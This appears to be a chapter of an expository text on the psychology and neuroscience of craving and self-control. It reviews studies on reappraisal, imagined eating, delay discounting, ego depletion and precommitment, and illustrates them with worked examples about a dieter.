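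Distraction takes a child's mind off a marshmallow without changing how she sees it. In 1975 Mischel and Nancy Baker tried to change how children saw treats by suggesting different ways to think about them. Children who imagined marshmallows as fluffy white clouds waited longer than children who thought about how sweet and chewy they were. Children of about four and a half who can see a treat tend to think about eating it, and imagining clouds seems to have given them something else to think about while they looked at the marshmallows.

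A child who pictured the marshmallows as clouds must still have valued them as something to have later, even though the sight of them attracted her less, because otherwise she would have had no reason to go on waiting. In Dayan and colleagues' model of the pigeons, this would mean reducing v, which sets how strongly the thing in view attracts, without changing the learned value of holding back. Boysen and Berntson's chimpanzees got a similar benefit when the experimenters replaced sweets with numerals. The children made the replacement in their heads, though an adult had to suggest it.

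### Smokers who think about lung cancer

Thinking about consequences may also weaken an urge. The psychologist Hedy Kober and her colleagues devised a task in which people look at pictures of cigarettes and tempting food. On some rounds they think about the immediate effects of having the item, such as its good taste, and on others about the long-term effects of having it regularly, such as lung cancer. Kober, Kross and colleagues (2009) tested 42 smokers and 20 non-smokers in *Regulation of Craving by Cognitive Strategies in Cigarette Smokers*. Participants reported weaker food cravings when they thought about the long-term effects.

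In *Prefrontal–striatal pathway underlies cognitive regulation of craving*, Kober, Mende-Siedlecki and colleagues (2010) then gave the task to smokers in a brain scanner. According to Live Science, the 21 smokers cut their cravings for cigarettes and for food by about a third. When they thought about harm, activity rose in parts of the prefrontal cortex and fell in the ventral striatum. A statistical analysis suggested that the prefrontal activity lowered craving through the ventral striatum, but correlations can't prove that one region acted on the other.

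Nickel‐Grenke, Wüllhorst and colleagues (2026), in *Regulation of Craving*, repeated the task with 68 men who smoked at least eight cigarettes a day. They asked the men not to smoke or eat for three hours beforehand. Each man saw 100 pictures and rated his craving after each one from 1 to 5. The ratings were much lower when the men thought about harm. The average drop was 1.78 times the standard deviation of the individual drops, so if those drops followed a bell curve, about 96 per cent of the men reported less craving. The effect was almost as large for food as for cigarettes, so it isn't limited to acquired tastes.

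About half of the men had first held a hand in icy water for three minutes, believing that a camera was recording their signs of distress. This moderate stress raised their levels of the stress hormone cortisol, but they reduced their cravings for cigarettes just as well as the others, even though stress may impair planning in the game with rockets. How strongly a man preferred a small sum of money soon to a larger sum later also made no difference to how well he reduced his cravings.

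The scans again showed less activity in the ventral striatum when the men thought about harm. They also showed less in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes that helps represent how much a person values something. Activity in another part of the prefrontal cortex rose, as in the earlier experiment, but the rise was small and appeared only when the researchers limited their search to regions they had chosen in advance.

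It is harder to tell how much the smokers reduced their craving, because the men never simply looked at a picture without thinking about pleasure or harm. Part of the difference in craving may have come from thoughts of pleasure raising it, rather than thoughts of harm lowering it. Nickel‐Grenke and colleagues acknowledge this, and cite a study of cocaine users in which thinking about immediate pleasure raised craving above its ordinary level.

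The word "craving" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to how strongly the smell of a bun attracts the dieter or to the overall value she places on eating it. In the invented figures, the taste is worth 1 and breaking her diet is worth −0.7, so the overall value is 0.3. If she reports the overall value when asked how much she craves the bun, thinking about her diet will lower her answer from 1 to 0.3, even if the smell attracts her as strongly as before. Brain scans don't resolve the ambiguity, because Daw and colleagues found that signals in the ventral striatum reflect planned values as well as stored ones. Activity there might fall simply because she has included the harm in her calculation.

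An experiment with 42 young smokers avoids part of this problem. In *Behavioral and neural markers of cigarette craving regulation*, the participants watched videos, some of which featured smoking, and were told to take either a "close" or a "far" perspective. The "far" instruction gave them no new reason not to smoke, yet they reported less craving after it, and their ventral striatum was less active. People may therefore be able to weaken a craving by changing how they look at a cue, as Mischel and Baker's children seem to have done, without thinking of more reasons to resist it. The smokers could still have guessed what the instruction was for.

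### Eating in the imagination

Thinking about food usually makes people want it more. *Effects of Imagined Consumption and Simulated Eating Movements on Food Intake* cites evidence that such thoughts increase craving, hunger and salivation. In 2010, however, Carey Morewedge and colleagues found that repeating the thoughts enough times could have the opposite effect.

*Mental Imagery and Food Consumption* describes an experiment in which people imagined eating either 3 or 30 M&M's and were then given real ones to eat. Those who had imagined eating 30 ate less than those who had imagined eating 3, and less than a control group who had imagined putting coins into a laundry machine. The effect was specific to the food, since imagining eating M&M's did not reduce how much cheese people ate.

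Real eating also puts people off the particular food they have eaten, but here the participants seem to have lost some of their appetite for a food they had only imagined eating. The evidence is also better in one respect than a rating of craving, because the researchers measured how much people ate. A participant trying to be helpful would probably have expected imagining 30 sweets to make her hungrier.

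Morewedge and colleagues concluded that people desired the food less but did not find it less tasty. If that is right, repeatedly imagining eating it reduced "wanting" but not "liking".

*Mental imagery interventions reduce subsequent food intake* reports the same effect with gummy bears and walnuts. In its second experiment, the effect was weaker in people who had first done a task meant to tire their self-control. The proposed explanation is that repeatedly imagining a food takes mental effort, so tired people do it less well. Psychologists dispute whether self-control tires at all, but if it does, the dieter might have the least success with this method at the end of a long day. She would also need patience, because stopping after three imaginary bites could leave her hungrier than when she began.

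### Imagining next month

The dieter could try to make the benefits of her diet more attractive instead of making the bun less attractive. People tend to value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it, which psychologists call delay discounting. In 2010 Jan Peters and Christian Büchel offered people choices between money soon and more money later. Some of the choices came with a reminder of something the person had planned to do around the time of the later payment. According to *The role of simulation in intertemporal choices*, these reminders made people more willing to wait.

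Other researchers have repeatedly found that imagining the future reduces discounting. O'Donnell, Hollis-Hansen and Epstein (2018), in *Mix and Match*, asked 160 adults to imagine either future events or recent ones. Those who imagined future events discounted delayed money less, so the effect isn't just due to having something vivid in mind. Duff, Olsen and colleagues (2024), in *A fragile effect*, describe the effect of future imagery as reliable, but in their own three experiments, remembering past events had an inconsistent effect. Jeffrey Stein and colleagues reported in 2016 that imagining the future reduced smoking as well as discounting.

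It is less clear why imagining future events makes people value later payments more. Someone who pictures herself on holiday next month might see how she could spend the money there, which would make the later payment seem more valuable. If that were the whole explanation, the imagined event would have to happen at about the time of the payment. O'Donnell and colleagues found that future events worked about as well when their timing didn't match. *Imagining Events Alternative to the Present Can Attenuate Delay Discounting* suggests a broader explanation. Imagining an event may help by taking people's minds off the present, in which case the event need not be in the future, and picturing a planned holiday works partly as a distraction.

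Money is not an innate reward, so experiments with money can't show whether a vividly imagined meal affects the brain's hunger circuits the way a nearby meal would.

### Being told what to expect

People can learn what rewards to expect from being told about them, while a rat has to learn by pressing levers. If a friend tells the dieter that a bakery across town makes wonderful buns, she will expect good buns before she has been there. *Developmental Changes in Learning* describes two ways to add such advice to the rule for stored values.

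One is to start with a higher value. Suppose her friend's praise gives the new bakery a stored value of 0.8 instead of 0, but its buns are good (worth 1) only half the time and worth 0 otherwise. With a learning rate of 0.2, the value will fall to about 0.53 on average after ten visits, as her experience outweighs the advice.

The other way, which comes from Bradley Doll and colleagues, lets the advice affect learning itself. Good results count for more and bad results for less. In a simplified form, with b as a number of at least 1 that represents the strength of the advice, the rule becomes

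V ← V + bη(r − V) if the reward is better than expected

V ← V + (η/b)(r − V) if the reward is worse than expected

V stops drifting when the average gain equals the average loss. If the buns are good half the time, this happens when b(1 − V) = V/b, so V = b²/(1 + b²).

| Strength of the advice (b) | Value around which V settles |
| --- | --- |
| 1 (no effect) | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.80 |
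| 3 | 0.90 |

If b is 2, the dieter will keep valuing the bakery at about 0.8, however many bad buns she eats there. Her belief has permanently changed what she learns from reward, but it hasn't changed r, which is still zero when she eats a stale bun.

Brain scans also suggest that words affect how the reward system learns. In 2011 Jian Li, Mauricio Delgado and Elizabeth Phelps compared people who were told the odds in a gambling game in advance with people who had to learn them by playing. Prediction-error signals in the striatum were weaker in those told the odds, which makes sense because they had less to learn from each result.

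*How Instructions, Learning, and Expectations Shape Pain and Neurobiological Responses* describes a similar experiment that used punishment. Two groups saw the same signals, some of which came with an electric shock on 30 per cent of trials. From time to time the dangerous signal and the safe one swapped roles. The researchers told one group about each swap and let the other find out from the shocks. In the informed group, learned expectations in the striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex changed in response to the instruction, before any new shocks. Other studies have found that bodily reactions such as sweating can reverse just as quickly.

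However, *Instructed knowledge shapes feedback-driven aversive learning in striatum and orbitofrontal cortex*, the original paper on this experiment, reports that instructions did not affect learning in the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain that is important for learning about threats. A person may therefore believe a reassurance while her amygdala continues to learn from the shocks alone. The experiment used shocks, and the amygdala might respond differently to instructions about rewards.

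### Goals that pay nothing

Experimenters usually reward people with money or points, which people already value. In 2022, Samuel McDougle and colleagues tested whether an outcome with no previous value could also work as a reward. They told participants that one of two unfamiliar images counted as success, then let them learn which choices led to it. Participants did learn from these images, and reward-related regions of the brain responded to them much as they respond to points. Activity in the prefrontal cortex suggested that this region helped to make the images rewarding.

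In the learning rule, this is a bigger change than the one made by advice about a bakery. Advice affects how V changes, but here the person's goal seems to determine what counts as r. An image that meant nothing to her a minute ago produces something like a reward signal because she is trying to get it.

In most experiments on choice, the option people like best is also the one the task requires them to pick. To separate goals from rewards, Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, sometimes asked people to pick the worst option instead. How well an option fitted the current goal explained both choices and brain activity better than how rewarding it was. But they also found separate signals of expected reward, so people could treat the worst option as the right answer while part of the brain still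 responded to its low reward value.

This result makes the studies of craving harder to interpret. A picture of a cigarette is a better match for the task of imagining how good a smoke would be than for the task of imagining cancer. Some of the difference in brain activity might reflect that match rather than how much the smoker wants a cigarette. Frömer and colleagues didn't study smokers, so this is only a possibility.

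The dieter could set herself the goal of walking past the bakery ten mornings in a row. Each success might then feel rewarding, even though she gets nothing for it. (The goal may be rewarding in itself or only because of its link to innate rewards, such as other people's approval.) This new reward would compete with the bun without necessarily making the bun less appealing.

### Raising the signal directly

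People also try to motivate themselves without a particular outcome in mind, for instance with a pep talk. *Cognitive Neurostimulation* (MacInnes, Dickerson et al., 2016) tested whether this affects the ventral tegmental area, a part of the midbrain that contains dopamine cells. Participants in a scanner tried to raise their motivation using whatever thoughts they liked. Without training, their methods did not activate the area consistently.

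The researchers then gave people feedback on the activity in their own midbrain, so that they could see which thoughts raised it. *Cognitive Neurostimulation* reports that after this training, people could raise the activity without the feedback, and did so more than before training and more than control groups did.

Later research has been less consistent. *Analysis of individual differences in neurofeedback training illuminates successful self-regulation* notes that both healthy people and patients with cocaine addiction have learned to regulate midbrain activity while watching it on a display. But the evidence is mixed on whether they can still do it without the display, as they would need to in daily life. A stronger signal in the scanner also doesn't prove that midbrain cells released more dopamine.

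Even a clear success would be a limited kind of override. Someone who activates her midbrain by remembering a triumph may be giving the reward system a thought it already responds to. The training also teaches people to raise a general signal, while the dieter wants to reduce her response to one particular bun. Alison Adcock, who led the research, told Duke Today (2016) that her team had not yet tested whether the training changed behaviour.

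### Does it work outside the laboratory?

Several teams have tested whether people who practise reducing their cravings go on to consume less. In some of the experiments that Nickel‐Grenke and colleagues review, short training reduced how much of a snack people ate, and in one it did so even when people were under stress.

*Brief training in regulation of craving reduces cigarette smoking* (Lopez, Ochsner and Kober, 2022) reports two pilot studies, with 33 and 60 smokers, of a single training session on a computer. Some smokers practised thinking about the harm of smoking while looking at pictures designed to make them crave a cigarette, and others practised distracting themselves. A control group had no training. The trained groups cut down on cigarettes, and the reduction lasted until the final follow-up, up to a month later.

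However, the smokers reported their own smoking, and the control group did nothing comparable to the training session. People who have just spent a session learning to resist cigarettes may expect to smoke less, or feel they should report fewer cigarettes than they smoked. The study doesn't separate these influences from the effect of the thoughts.

*Randomized Trial of Mindfulness- and Reappraisal-Based Regulation of Craving Training* (Roos, Harp and colleagues, 2023) followed 92 daily smokers for longer. One group practised reappraisal, thinking about a temptation in a way that makes it less appealing. A second group practised mindfulness, which here meant accepting a craving without trying to get rid of it. A third group had no training. Both trained groups had cut down on smoking more than the untrained group by the fourth week, and both reported less craving when they saw pictures of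 smoking.

The people who had practised reappraisal began to smoke more again between weeks 4 and 16. Over the full 16 weeks, their reduction in smoking was no longer reliably larger than the untrained group's, while the mindfulness group's still was. However, a direct comparison found no difference in smoking between the two kinds of training, and the trial was too small to rule out a lasting benefit of reappraisal. Few people in any group quit smoking.

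The people who practised reappraisal had become better at reducing their cravings in the laboratory, so a lack of skill probably doesn't fully explain their relapse. They may have stopped using the technique. A smoker in a scanner is told to think about cancer when she sees a picture, but outside a pub she has to remember to do it, and want to, just when she would rather think about the cigarette. The mindfulness group's results also show that people can weaken a craving without arguing against it.

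### Can a belief change pleasure itself?

A smoker who craves a cigarette less might still enjoy it as much when she smokes it. To test whether thinking can change "liking", researchers need to vary only what people believe about something and measure their pleasure while they consume it.

Wine is convenient for testing this because people tend to assume that expensive wine is better. *Extrinsic Factors Underlying Food Valuation in the Human Brain* notes that shoppers generally avoid overpriced goods, but that a high price can make some goods more desirable by suggesting quality. In 2008, Hilke Plassmann and colleagues gave people sips of wine in a scanner and told them a price for each. As *Capuchin monkeys do not show human-like pricing effects* describes, people reported more pleasure from the same wine when it was labeled $45 or $90 than when it was labeled $5 or $10.

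The tasters might only have wanted to seem like people who appreciate good wine. But activity also rose in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes that tends to be more active when people find a taste pleasant. Schmidt, Skvortsova and colleagues, including Plassmann, repeated the basic experiment in *How context alters value* (2017) and analysed how price might influence pleasure. They found that the brain's valuation system, together with the front of the prefrontal cortex, linked the price to how pleasant people said the wine was.

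People can't easily fake activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, so these findings make it less likely that the drinkers were merely being polite about the expensive wine. They don't prove that the wine tasted better, because the same regions respond to many kinds of value. A drinker might have enjoyed the thought of having a $90 wine while its flavour stayed the same. Plassmann and colleagues found no effect of price in the areas that handle taste at earlier stages, including one in the brainstem. This would fit the idea that a belief about price changes overall enjoyment but not the inborn reaction to a taste, although a small experiment could easily have missed an effect in those areas.

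Capuchin monkeys don't show the human preference for higher-priced goods. This preference may therefore depend on ideas about price and quality that people learn from one another, which would make it a clear case of knowledge adding to a reward.

A planner can't change how rewarding something is whenever she likes. The drinkers enjoyed the wine more because they believed the label, but the dieter can't decide to believe that a fresh bun is stale. She can pretend that it is, much as the children pretended that marshmallows were clouds. But Mischel and Baker measured how long the children waited for the marshmallows, not how much they enjoyed eating them.

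## How do people resist temptation?

A dieter decides on Monday not to eat cake at a party on Saturday, but at the party she eats a slice. She already knew on Monday that there would be cake and that she would like it, so the main difference on Saturday is that the cake is close.

### Why do people change their minds?

Her change of mind could come simply from the way people discount delayed rewards. A formula that fits many choices by people and other animals is

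V = A/(1 + kD)

Here V is what a reward is worth now, A is what it would be worth if it came immediately, D is the delay, and k is a number that is larger for more impatient people. Psychologists call this hyperbolic discounting.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the cake will be worth 10 to the dieter when it is on her plate. She is going to a wedding ten days after the party, and keeping to her diet will let her fit into a dress she loves, which is worth 25 to her. Let k be 0.2 per day.

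| Days until the party | Cake | Dress | She prefers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 3.3 | 5.0 | Dress |
| 5 | 5.0 | 6.3 | Dress |
| 2 | 7.1 | 7.4 | Dress |
| 1 | 8.3 | 7.8 | Cake |
| 0 | 10.0 | 8.3 | Cake |

Both values rise as the days pass, but the cake's value rises faster and overtakes the other about 40 hours before the party. Psychologists call this a preference reversal.

She would never switch if each extra day of waiting reduced a reward's value by the same percentage, because moving the party would then change both values in the same proportion. Under the hyperbolic formula, waiting one day for the cake instead of getting it now reduces its value by 17 per cent, but waiting eleven days instead of ten reduces it by only 6 per cent. *Optimal Short-Sighted Rules*, an article that compares human choices with how animals search for food, points out that preferring early rewards isn't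 always a mistake, since a foraging animal can do very well from many small, quick gains.

The reward system seems to favour early rewards. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* reports that monkeys valued rewards delayed by 4, 8 and 16 seconds about 25, 50 and 75 per cent less than a reward that came after 2 seconds. Their dopamine cells also responded less to cues that predicted longer delays, even though the reward was the same size.

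People are far more patient than this, at least with money, but they differ a great deal. On average, the 184 participants in *Pavlovian impatience* valued €28 in 120 days the same as about €13 today, which corresponds to a k of about 0.01 per day. One person's figure could be as low as €1 (a k of 0.225) or as high as €28 (no discounting).

The psychiatrist George Ainslie proposed that people resist temptation by treating one choice as a precedent for many. Suppose the dieter expects a party every 30 days and, ten days after each one, an event she wants to be slimmer for. If she thinks only about tonight, the same formula values the cake at 10 and the later reward at 8.3, so she eats the cake. But if she believes that giving in tonight means giving in at the next two parties, she has to compare three cakes with three later rewards.

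| Party | Cake, valued tonight | Later reward, valued tonight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tonight | 10.0 | 8.3 |
| In 30 days | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| In 60 days | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Total | 12.2 | 12.8 |

The later rewards now outweigh the cake, although she is just as impatient and the cake is just as good as before. Her resolve depends on believing that tonight sets a precedent, so it will fail if she persuades herself that a friend's fortieth birthday doesn't count.

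### Does closeness itself make people act?

A reward close at hand is worth more, but it can also trigger an innate tendency to approach rewards, which Dayan and colleagues blame for much weakness of will. To test this explanation, a researcher has to make a reward immediate without making it more valuable.

*Pavlovian impatience* reports an experiment in which researchers first asked each person to choose between €28 in 120 days and various amounts today, until they found the amount she considered equally good. She then played a game with four gems, in which she had to learn by trial and error to press a key to collect two of them and leave the other two alone. The colour of a gem's border showed whether the right move could win her that amount today or the €28 later. Since she had treated the two rewards as equal, the colour shouldn't have affected how often she pressed.

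People pressed more often when they could win money today, but only by about 4 percentage points. The typical difference in earlier experiments that compared rewards with punishments was 13 points. When the researchers analysed the two kinds of round separately, the effect was reliable only for gems that people were supposed to leave alone. In everyday life, too, the difficulty with temptation is usually holding back. More impatient people also had more trouble leaving those gems alone when the reward was immediate.

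However, the two rewards may not have been equally valuable. When people rated them one at a time on a scale from 0 to 100, they gave the immediate reward an average of 74 and the delayed one 57. The bias towards pressing was reliable only in people who rated the immediate reward higher, so they may have pressed partly because they valued it more. The bias was also unrelated to how easily people said they gave in to temptation in daily life. The task also differed from temptations such as breaking a diet, because players who failed to hold back didn't get the reward that tempted them.

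In *Behavioral and Neural Evidence of Incentive Bias for Immediate Rewards* (Luo, Ainslie and colleagues, 2009), people also earned matched rewards, this time by pressing a button as fast as they could. They were faster when the reward was immediate. Players in the gem game were no faster for immediate rewards, even though the 2009 experiment was a model for the game.

The inborn response therefore seems to explain little of people's impatience when the reward is money on a screen. It may be stronger with food that people can see and smell. The experiments in which dogs and chicks ran straight at their food suggest this. Approach and discounting could also combine at the party. The cake would gain value for the dieter as Saturday came nearer, and the sight of it would then draw the dieter across the room.

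### Do two systems fight, or does one system weigh more things?

Many people experience temptation as a struggle between two parts of themselves. In 2004 Samuel McClure and colleagues reported that brain scans supported this picture. They scanned 14 people as they chose between a smaller amount of money sooner and a larger amount at least two weeks later. Sometimes the smaller amount was available that day, and sometimes people had to wait for either one.

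The ventral striatum and other areas that receive a lot of dopamine were more active when one option was money that day. Areas at the side of the prefrontal cortex and in the parietal cortex were active for every choice. When people turned down money that day for a larger amount later, these areas were relatively more active than the areas that receive a lot of dopamine. McClure and colleagues concluded that one system responds mainly to immediate rewards and that another can also take distant ones into account.

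They connected this idea with a second formula for discounting. An immediate reward keeps its full value, A, but a delayed one is worth

V = β × δᴰ × A

where β (beta) and δ (delta) are numbers between 0 and 1. The β applies to every delayed reward, however long the delay, so it gives immediate rewards a special advantage. If β is 0.8 and δ is 0.99 per day, someone will take $10 today over $12 tomorrow, which is worth only $9.50 to her. But if both payments come 30 days later, they are worth about $5.90 and $7.00, and she will wait the extra day. McClure and colleagues proposed that the dopamine-rich areas produce the β and the prefrontal and parietal areas produce the δ.

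*Time Discounting for Primary Rewards* (McClure, Ericson and colleagues, 2007) extended the work to thirsty people who chose between small amounts of juice or water over a few minutes. The dopamine-rich areas again responded more when one of the drinks was available immediately. When the researchers delayed every drink by ten minutes, the extra response to the earliest drink disappeared.

Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher argued in 2007 that these results had a simpler explanation. People value money more if they can have it today, so an area that tracks the value of any reward, immediate or delayed, will be more active when money is available today. To test this, they offered people the same immediate amount every time and varied only the delayed one. Activity in the ventral striatum and the other areas that McClure and colleagues had linked to impatience rose and fell with how much each person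 valued the delayed money. This should not have happened if those areas responded only to immediate rewards.

Other evidence fits Kable and Glimcher's view. In *Pubertal testosterone correlates with adolescent impatience and dorsal striatal activity*, adolescents showed more activity in the nucleus accumbens when they chose to wait for the larger reward than when they took the smaller one, probably because they waited only when they thought the larger reward was well worth it. On the two-system account, this area should have pushed them toward the smaller reward.

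Kable and Glimcher (2010), in *An "as soon as possible" effect in human intertemporal decision making*, propose that people discount a reward according to how much later it comes than the soonest one available. If the dieter compares the cake with the dress on Monday, the cake is the sooner reward, so she doesn't discount it for the five-day wait. The comparison is 10 to 8.3, as it is on Saturday, so the theory surprisingly implies that she should want the cake all week. Glimcher, Kable and Louie, in *Neuroeconomic Studies of Impulsivity*, collected at least 576 choices from each of ten people and report that these choices fitted neither the standard economic model nor models of inner conflict.

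If this is right, people may reverse their preferences less often than the hyperbolic formula predicts, at least when they actually have to choose between two sums of money. People do break resolutions, but someone who makes one on Monday may be thinking only about her diet, without comparing it with a slice of cake.

The idea of two systems also has a problem that doesn't depend on brain scans. *Pavlovian impatience* points out that if one system contained all of a person's motives and the other only controlled them, the second would have no reason to intervene. For example, it could resist the cake for the sake of the dress only if it valued the dress.

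### Taste and health

In 2009 Todd Hare, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel studied how dieters weigh taste against health. They scanned the brains of 37 self-reported dieters. Each person rated 50 foods for taste and then for health, then chose between each food and one they had rated neutral on both. Health clearly influenced the choices of 19 dieters, who often turned down foods they considered tasty but unhealthy. The other 18 mostly chose whichever food they found tastier.

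In both groups, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which helps to represent value, followed how much the person wanted the food. In the dieters who turned down unhealthy foods, it reflected both taste and health. In the others it reflected only taste. A simple formula captures the difference:

value of a food = taste + w × healthiness

Suppose that a bun scores 1 for taste and −2 for healthiness, and that the neutral food scores 0. A dieter who gives healthiness a weight (w) of 0 values the bun at 1 and eats it. With a w of 0.3 she values it at 0.4 and still eats it, but with a w of 0.8 she values it at −0.6 and takes the neutral food. She can resist the bun with a single estimate of value that takes health into account, without needing a second system with its own goals to override the first.

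When the successful dieters turned down a tasty, unhealthy food, there was more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, towards the top and side of the frontal lobes. Further analysis suggested that this region influenced the area that represented value, which may be how health came to count in their choices. As with the smokers who thought about cancer, the scans can't prove that one region influenced the other.

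Bernd Figner and colleagues tested the role of the lateral prefrontal cortex more directly in 2010. They used magnetic pulses to disrupt it briefly before people made choices about money. Disrupting the left side made people more likely to choose an immediate reward over a larger, later one. Disrupting the right side did not have this effect. The pulses also made no difference when both rewards were in the future.

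So the lateral prefrontal cortex helps people to wait. But Figner and colleagues also asked people how attractive each reward was, and disrupting the area with pulses didn't change the answers. This is a problem for the simplest version of Hare and colleagues' account. If the area helps by giving the later reward more weight in a single estimate of value, disrupting it should have made that reward seem less attractive.

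The mismatch between choices and ratings in *Pavlovian impatience* suggests how people might resist temptation. Having to choose may prompt them to give more weight to the future, with help from the lateral prefrontal cortex, while rating one reward at a time doesn't. *Pavlovian impatience* considers this explanation among others, but psychologists have known for decades that ratings and choices can disagree for other reasons too.

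Other brain areas also seem to help people wait. *The right temporoparietal junction enables delay of gratification* describes an experiment that used magnetic stimulation on an area where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. The results suggest that this area helps people to concentrate on their future, which is closer to keeping a goal in mind than to suppressing an urge.

Planning, memory and attention probably all influence a shared estimate of what each option is worth. On balance, the evidence counts against the idea that the reward system values only immediate rewards and a separate, rational system values everything else. When a dieter turns down cake, the brain areas that respond to reward may themselves register refusing it as the better option. She may still feel drawn to the cake, because an inborn response to the sight of food need not follow that estimate.

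### Does willpower run out?

Resisting temptation can be tiring. In 1998 Roy Baumeister and colleagues proposed that self-control uses up a limited supply of something like energy, so a person who has just resisted one temptation has less left for the next. They called this ego depletion.

In a well-known experiment, 67 hungry students came to a laboratory that smelled of freshly baked chocolate biscuits. Some were allowed to eat the biscuits, and others had to eat radishes while the biscuits sat in front of them. Everyone then worked on puzzles without knowing that they had no solution. On average, the students who ate radishes gave up after about 8 minutes, and those who ate biscuits gave up after about 19.

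Hundreds of similar experiments followed. Researchers usually describe the size of the effect with d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. A 2010 review combined 198 tests and found a d of 0.62. If scores follow a bell curve, this means about 73 per cent of rested people would do better than the average depleted person, compared with 50 per cent if depletion made no difference.

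That figure was probably too high, because journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect. Three large projects avoided this problem by having many laboratories run the same kind of experiment and reporting all the results together.

| Project | Laboratories | Participants | d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hagger and colleagues, 2016 | 23 | 2,141 | 0.04 |
| Vohs and colleagues, 2021 | 36 | 3,531 | 0.06 |
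| Dang and colleagues, 2021 | 12 | 1,775 | 0.10 |

With an effect size (d) of 0.06, about 52 per cent of rested people would do better than the average depleted person. The effects in the first two projects were too small to distinguish from zero, while the effect in the third was statistically reliable but very small.

Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs replied that the 2016 project hadn't tested their theory properly. In the first part of that experiment, people watched words on a screen and pressed a key when they saw the letter e, except when it was near another vowel. In earlier experiments, people first got used to responding to every e, so they had a habit to override. Baumeister and Vohs argued that without that step, the task didn't require much self-control.

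The objection was reasonable, but Vohs then led the larger of the two projects in 2021, which used different tasks. The researchers calculated that the results were four times more likely if depletion had no effect than if it had the modest effect they expected. Two analyses that were not part of the original plan gave depletion more support. The effect was slightly larger, at 0.08, when the researchers included people they had planned to exclude, and it was stronger in people who felt more tired. Because these analyses were unplanned, their findings need a further test.

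A few minutes of demanding work therefore do little to weaken self-control, at least in the tasks that psychologists have used. These projects can't show whether a ten-hour shift would weaken it. Koi (2026) writes in *Value-deflationist self-control* that the ego-depletion hypothesis has failed to replicate and that there is no sign of any single resource or mechanism behind self-control.

### Effort as a cost

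If willpower isn't a fuel that runs out, something else must explain why resisting temptation feels hard and why people sometimes give in. The brain may treat mental effort as something to avoid, as it seems to when people plan less in games that require more thought. In 2013, Robert Kurzban and colleagues suggested that the feeling of effort reflects what else a person could be doing with the same mental capacity. On this view, doing accounts for an hour feels hard partly because the person could be looking at their phone.

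In the invented bakery figures, walking past was worth 0.4 to the dieter and going in was worth 0.27. Suppose that in the morning, the effort of holding back subtracts 0.05 from the value of walking past. Walking past is then worth 0.35, so she does it. If the effort subtracts 0.2 after a long day, walking past is worth only 0.2, and she goes in. She hasn't run out of anything, and she would still resist in the evening if keeping to the diet became more important. If walking past were worth 0.5 before subtracting effort, it would be worth 0.3 afterward, which is more than 0.27.

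Researchers can test whether willpower runs out, because a stronger reason to use it shouldn't help once it is gone. In 2003 Mark Muraven and Elisaveta Slessareva found that people who had already used self-control did worse on a second task, but not when they had a strong enough reason to do well, such as money or the belief that their work would help others. Defenders of the depletion theory now say that people start to conserve willpower long before it runs out, and use more of it when something important is at stake. This makes it hard to think of a short experiment that could show whether willpower is running low or effort is starting to seem less worthwhile.

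Whichever theory is right, the effort of resisting makes people more likely to give in, regardless of how good the cake is. It also gives them a reason to look for easier ways to keep to their plans.

### Avoiding the temptation

People have more choice about which temptations they encounter in daily life than in laboratory experiments, where researchers present the temptation. In a study published in 2012 by Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues, 205 adults in Germany spent a week carrying a device that signalled several times a day. At each signal, they reported whether they had a desire, whether it conflicted with another goal and what they had done about it.

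Participants reported 7,827 desires, most of which caused little or no conflict. They acted on about 70 per cent of the desires they didn't try to resist and 17 per cent of those they tried to resist. Trying to resist therefore seems fairly effective, although people may be more likely to try when they think they can succeed, and participants were reporting their own successes.

More surprisingly, people who scored high on a questionnaire about self-control reported fewer conflicts with temptation and resisted less often. If they were just better at winning these struggles, they might be expected to have at least as many as anyone else. Marina Milyavskaya and Michael Inzlicht found something similar when they followed students through a term. Students who experienced fewer temptations made more progress towards their goals, but how much effort they put into resisting made little difference.

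These are correlations, so they don't prove that avoiding temptation makes people successful. Some people may simply have weaker urges. But a person who foresees a struggle can often avoid it. The dieter could eat before the party, or walk to work along a street with no bakery.

A more drastic method is precommitment, which means removing or penalising a tempting option before the temptation arrives. In the hyperbolic example, the dieter prefers the dress until about 40 hours before the party. If on Monday she promises to help a friend move house on Saturday evening, it won't matter that she would have changed her mind by Friday.

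In 2013, Molly Crockett and colleagues compared precommitment with willpower. They used erotic pictures as rewards, which the male participants could enjoy during the experiment. Each man could see a picture he liked less straight away or wait for one he liked more. In some rounds, the immediate picture stayed available while he waited, so he needed willpower to resist it. In others, he could precommit by removing that option at the start.

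The men were more likely to get the better picture when they could commit in advance, and the benefit was largest for those who found it hardest to wait. While they waited, the lateral prefrontal cortex was active, much as in the earlier experiments on self-control. When they decided to commit, the most active area was the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain. The brain therefore seems to handle committing in advance differently from holding out.

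### Commitments with real money

Precommitment also works outside the laboratory for some people. In a trial published in 2006, Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin offered customers of a bank in the Philippines a savings account from which they couldn't withdraw money until they reached a date or savings goal they had chosen. It paid no more interest than an ordinary account, so customers who were sure they would leave their savings alone had no reason to want it. About 28 per cent of those offered the account opened one. After a year, average savings had risen by about 80 percentage points more among everyone offered the account, including those who declined it, than in a comparison group.

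Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman tried something similar with smokers in 2010. They offered smokers an account to pay money into for six months, followed by a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed would get their money back, and those who failed would lose it to charity. Only 11 per cent accepted, but smokers who received the offer, including those who turned it down, were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than a control group. The difference was still there in a surprise test at 12 months, six months after the smokers had got their deposits back or lost them.

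Low take-up is a serious limitation of deposit schemes. In 2015 Scott Halpern and colleagues compared ordinary rewards for giving up smoking with schemes in which smokers risked some of their own money. About 90 per cent of smokers offered a reward accepted it, but only 14 per cent of those offered a deposit scheme did. Rewards therefore helped more people overall, although deposits seemed to work better for people who would have accepted either.

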